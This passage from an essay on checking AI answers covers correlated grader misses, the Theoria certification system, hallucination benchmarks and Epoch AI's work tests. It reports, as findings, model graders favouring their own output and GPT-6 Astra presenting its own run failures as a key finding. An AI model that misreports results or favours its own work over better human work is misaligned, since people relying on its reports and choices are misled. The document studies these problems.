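Now suppose that the model always gives the same answer to the same question, and that this answer is right for four questions in five. Its attempts will always agree, even when the answer is wrong, so repeating a question can't expose an error. This model is like the steady agent in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison.

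Real models fall between the two. In the SimpleQA experiment, nearly a third of GPT-5's wrong answers were stable enough to pass the agreement check. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, also warn that confidence based on repeated samples can be too high when a model's mistakes are consistent.

### Why a second checker may add little

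Two different checkers can also miss the same false answers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are false and that each checker misses 10% of false answers. The first misses 10. If the second checker's misses are unrelated to the first's, it catches nine of those 10, and the joint miss rate is 1%. If both checkers miss the same answers, all 10 remain and the joint miss rate is 10%.

In general,

joint miss rate = (share the first misses) × (share of those that the second also misses).

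Testing each checker separately doesn't measure how often they miss the same false answers. Suppose five of 100 false answers repeat a myth that both checkers accept, and each checker independently misses five of the other 95. Each has a 10% miss rate, but together they miss 5 + 5 × 5/95, or about 5.3, on average. Adding a third checker that also accepts the myth would not catch those five. Measuring this overlap requires running all the checkers on the same set of answers already known to be false.

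### Models as graders

A *model grader* reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict or a score. If it has an answer key, it only has to check whether two answers match, which it does fairly reliably. The two models that graded Theoria's answers against the key agreed on 184 of 185. Without a key, the grader depends on what it learned in training, and Wang's argument about unlabelled data showed that no such grader can come with a guarantee.

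Graders are worst at detecting what an argument leaves out. When GPT-5.5 checked whole arguments, it detected 19 of 20 arithmetic mistakes but only 20 of 32 hidden premises, such as the assumption that a isn't zero in the step from ax = a to x = 1.

Models used as graders can also favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more capable models were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more. Replacing a grader with a stronger model therefore doesn't remove the bias, although it may improve the grading in other ways.

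An outside reference helps a grader tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on simulated diagnoses, in which an AI agent orders examinations for a patient from a hospital database and then names a disease. At each step, a grader estimates the probability that the step agrees with a clinical guideline. These estimates significantly separated right diagnoses from wrong ones only when the grader was given a guideline.

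The system then combines the ratings by adding their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the odds. Ratings of 80%, 50% and 90% correspond to odds of 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 9 to 1, and the product is 36 to 1, or 97%. That would be correct if each rating were a calibrated and independent piece of evidence. Three ratings of one patient by the same grader are not independent, so Zhang and colleagues use cases with known outcomes to fit a weight for the total log-odds. A weight of one half, for example, reduces the odds to √36 = 6 to 1, or 86%.

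The complete system, which consults extra guidelines when it is uncertain, reached an AUROC above 0.94 and a Brier score below 0.10. When it chose among several attempts at each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 77.5%. The tests covered only three diseases, all with explicit guidelines. A correct diagnosis could look wrong if the patient had unusual symptoms.

### Predicting mistakes from a record

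A *correctness predictor* is a model trained on past answers, marked right or wrong, to predict whether an answer will be correct. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has special insight into its own mistakes. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B, trained the same way to predict whether Llama would answer correctly, was right 78.2% of the time.

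When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen predicted Llama's mistakes better than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. This fits Sarfati and colleagues' finding that probes of a model's internal numbers beat its stated confidence, since they didn't compare the probes with another model trained to predict its mistakes.

Xiao and colleagues then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. The table shows how well different predictors judged answers to MMLU questions.

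| Predictor | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | Calibration error | Gemma 3 27B: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained, asked for a percentage | 0.833 | 0.161 | 0.725 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on that model's record | 0.857 | 0.017 | 0.811 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on eight models' records | 0.890 | 0.023 | 0.865 | 0.029 |

The calibration is very good. The best predictor's verdicts were correct 83.6% of the time, but this is less impressive than it looks. Gemma is right on 78.8% of the questions, so a predictor that labelled every answer "right" would be correct about that often.

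Training the predictors took roughly 10,000 marked answers per model. These are available for benchmarks but seldom for the questions a business asks. The predictors also transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. Recalibrating with 5% of the new dataset, or about 700 marked answers, brought their calibration error and accuracy level with those of a predictor trained on that dataset. The models were fairly old, and I expect the lesson about records to hold for longer than the percentages.

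### Systems that certify some answers and decline the rest

Saldivar and Slivinski's system, Theoria, either certifies an answer or withholds it. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of *states*, each a list of what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation or a fact stated in the problem as its justification.

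Separate model graders then check only whether each step's justification accounts for everything that changed. For example, the step from ax = a to x = 1 works only if a isn't zero, so the grader should reject it if no earlier state includes that condition. Another model can overrule merely pedantic objections. If a real objection remains, the system tries to repair the argument and eventually declines to answer if it can't.

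Breaking arguments up in this way raised the number of hidden premises caught from 20 to 29 out of 32, but made no difference for arithmetic mistakes. It can't catch a misreading that affects the whole argument. If the first state changes "at most" to "at least" and its grader misses the change, every later step can still be valid.

The main test used 185 questions from a cleaned-up subset of Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. The table compares Theoria with a single grader, Claude Opus, that was allowed to abstain.

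| | Theoria | Single grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers certified | 105 (57%) | 148 (80%) |
| Certified answers that match the key | 96 (91.4%) | 134 (90.5%) |
| Declined answers that are wrong | 27.5% | 44.4% |

Theoria would have had an error rate of 16.2% if it had returned every answer. It roughly halved that rate, to 8.6%, by declining to return 80 answers, but 58 of those were correct. Because there were so few questions, the 95% interval for its 91.4% accuracy on the returned answers is wide, from 84.5% to 95.4%.

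The paper also gives the error rate among declined answers as 42.5%, and so claims that they are five times as likely to be wrong as certified ones. But 42.5% of the 80 declined answers is 34 wrong answers, more than the 30 in the whole set. The 27.5% figure fits the total and makes declined answers about three times as likely to be wrong.

Saldivar and Slivinski emphasise that the single grader certified 14 wrong answers and Theoria only nine. But the single grader also certified 43 more answers overall, so its error rate was almost the same. Of their 105 most confident verdicts each, Claude Opus got 97 right and GPT-5.5 got 98. Saldivar and Slivinski accept that precision alone doesn't justify the more elaborate system. Theoria's clearer advantage is a written record in which a person can find the step that went wrong.

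Theoria often declines to certify an answer more because of the argument's format than because the answer is doubtful. On 65 graduate-level science questions, it certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right. Of the 31 it declined to certify, 26 were also right. It certified only seven of 22 answers in organic chemistry, where reasoning about a synthesis is hard to break into steps of the three permitted types.

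### Mistakes in the answer key

Precision figures like these also depend on the accuracy of the answer key. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, a perfect system would score 95%, and a system that is right on 98% of questions would score about 93%, assuming its errors are unrelated to the key's.

Saldivar and Slivinski asked a panel of four AI judges to examine the nine certified answers that disagreed with the key. The panel consistently favoured Theoria's answer in two cases and the key in one, and the other six were ambiguous. Counting the two answers favoured by the panel as correct gives 98 right out of 105, or 93.3%. Counting the six ambiguous ones as well gives 104, or 99.0%. The paper reaches its "favorable" figure of 100% by also counting the answer that the panel judged wrong.

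All of these adjustments raise the score because the panel looked only at disagreements. Some of the 96 matching answers may match a mistake in the key, and finding those would lower the score. The judges were Claude and GPT models, from the same families as the models that graded the experiment. In one case, three of the four judges favoured Theoria's answer when they didn't know which answer was official, but only one did once they knew.

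### Whether the methods miss the same errors

The experiment also measures shared failures, which is rare. Of the 30 wrong answers available, Theoria certified eight (the paper counts eight in this comparison instead of nine), Claude Opus eight and GPT-5.5 seven. If their failures were unrelated, Theoria and Claude Opus would share about 8 × 8/30 = 2.1, and the two single graders, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, would share about 8 × 7/30 = 1.9.

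Theoria and Claude Opus missed two of the same wrong answers, as expected if their misses were independent. The two single graders had four misses in common, as did Theoria and GPT-5.5, about twice the number expected. All three methods missed the same two wrong answers, compared with about 0.5 expected. The counts are too small to show which pair of checkers is best, but they suggest that combining methods helps less than multiplying their miss rates would imply.

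Checking answers still helps. All three methods certified 67 answers, of which 65 (97%) were right. Someone else has to answer the remaining 64% of the questions.

### Review by people

Those questions usually go to a person. The error rate of human review is hard to measure because other checks are normally judged against human verdicts, so most evidence comes from cases where someone checked the reviewers. Experts wrote and vetted the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, yet a later project had to revise some and mark others as uncertain. Mohri and Hashimoto found so many mistakes in crowd workers' labels that they redid the labelling themselves.

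Based on Theoria's figures, if people reviewed only the 80 declined answers (43% of the 185) and corrected every mistake, the overall error rate would fall from 16% to about 5%. If they caught 90% of the mistakes, it would fall to about 6%. Reviewing all 185 answers with the same 90% success rate would bring it below 2%. Most of the errors left after reviewing only the declined answers would be in the certified answers, which nobody would have checked.

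### False answers on a knowledge benchmark

Current models still give false answers when they could decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. Its main score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so declining a question neither raises nor lowers the score.

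When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that created it. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models had positive scores, and that the highest was 13. GPT-6 Astra later scored 44 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page.

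In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score on the new version, 67, and reports that it answered 79% of questions correctly. The difference between these figures implies that it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the remaining 9%.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not get right. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 79% of questions correctly and 12% wrongly, so its rate is about 12/21, or 57%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, 4%. A model can have a lower hallucination rate than another and still be wrong more often when it answers. For example, a model that answered 20% of questions correctly and 12% wrongly, and declined the rest,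 would have a rate of 12/80, or 15%. But 38% of its answers would be wrong (12 of 32), compared with 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's (12 of 91). A low rate shows that a model tends to decline when it doesn't know, but a user also needs to know how often the answers it gives are right.

The main score is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. With a penalty of 9, which matches a 90% confidence threshold, the same answers from Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29.

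Memorised questions don't seem to distort the results much. Across 86 models, scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of those on the private ones. The questions are deliberately hard, though, so 12% does not estimate how often the model is wrong in everyday use.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to get closer to everyday use by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics, planning research and analysing data. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

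Checking individual facts isn't enough to catch a false conclusion. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was accurate and would have passed a citation check, but the conclusion was false.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports another round in November, again with six models and grading by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees. The ranking partly agrees with the benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads on AA-Omniscience, also ranked above GPT-6.2 Astra in this round. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own work, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

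Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results can differ from performance at work partly because benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks. In Epoch's October round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgment.

Epoch's tests have the opposite selection effect. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are ones that models still fail. The tasks also all come from Epoch, whose staff set the standard, and 11 are too few to estimate a failure rate for office work in general.

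In the November round, models also preferred their own output to better human work. Yang and colleagues measured the same bias, but in this setting it would affect a decision. An agent choosing between its own draft and a colleague's could discard the better one, and a second copy of the same model, asked to review the choice, might well approve it.
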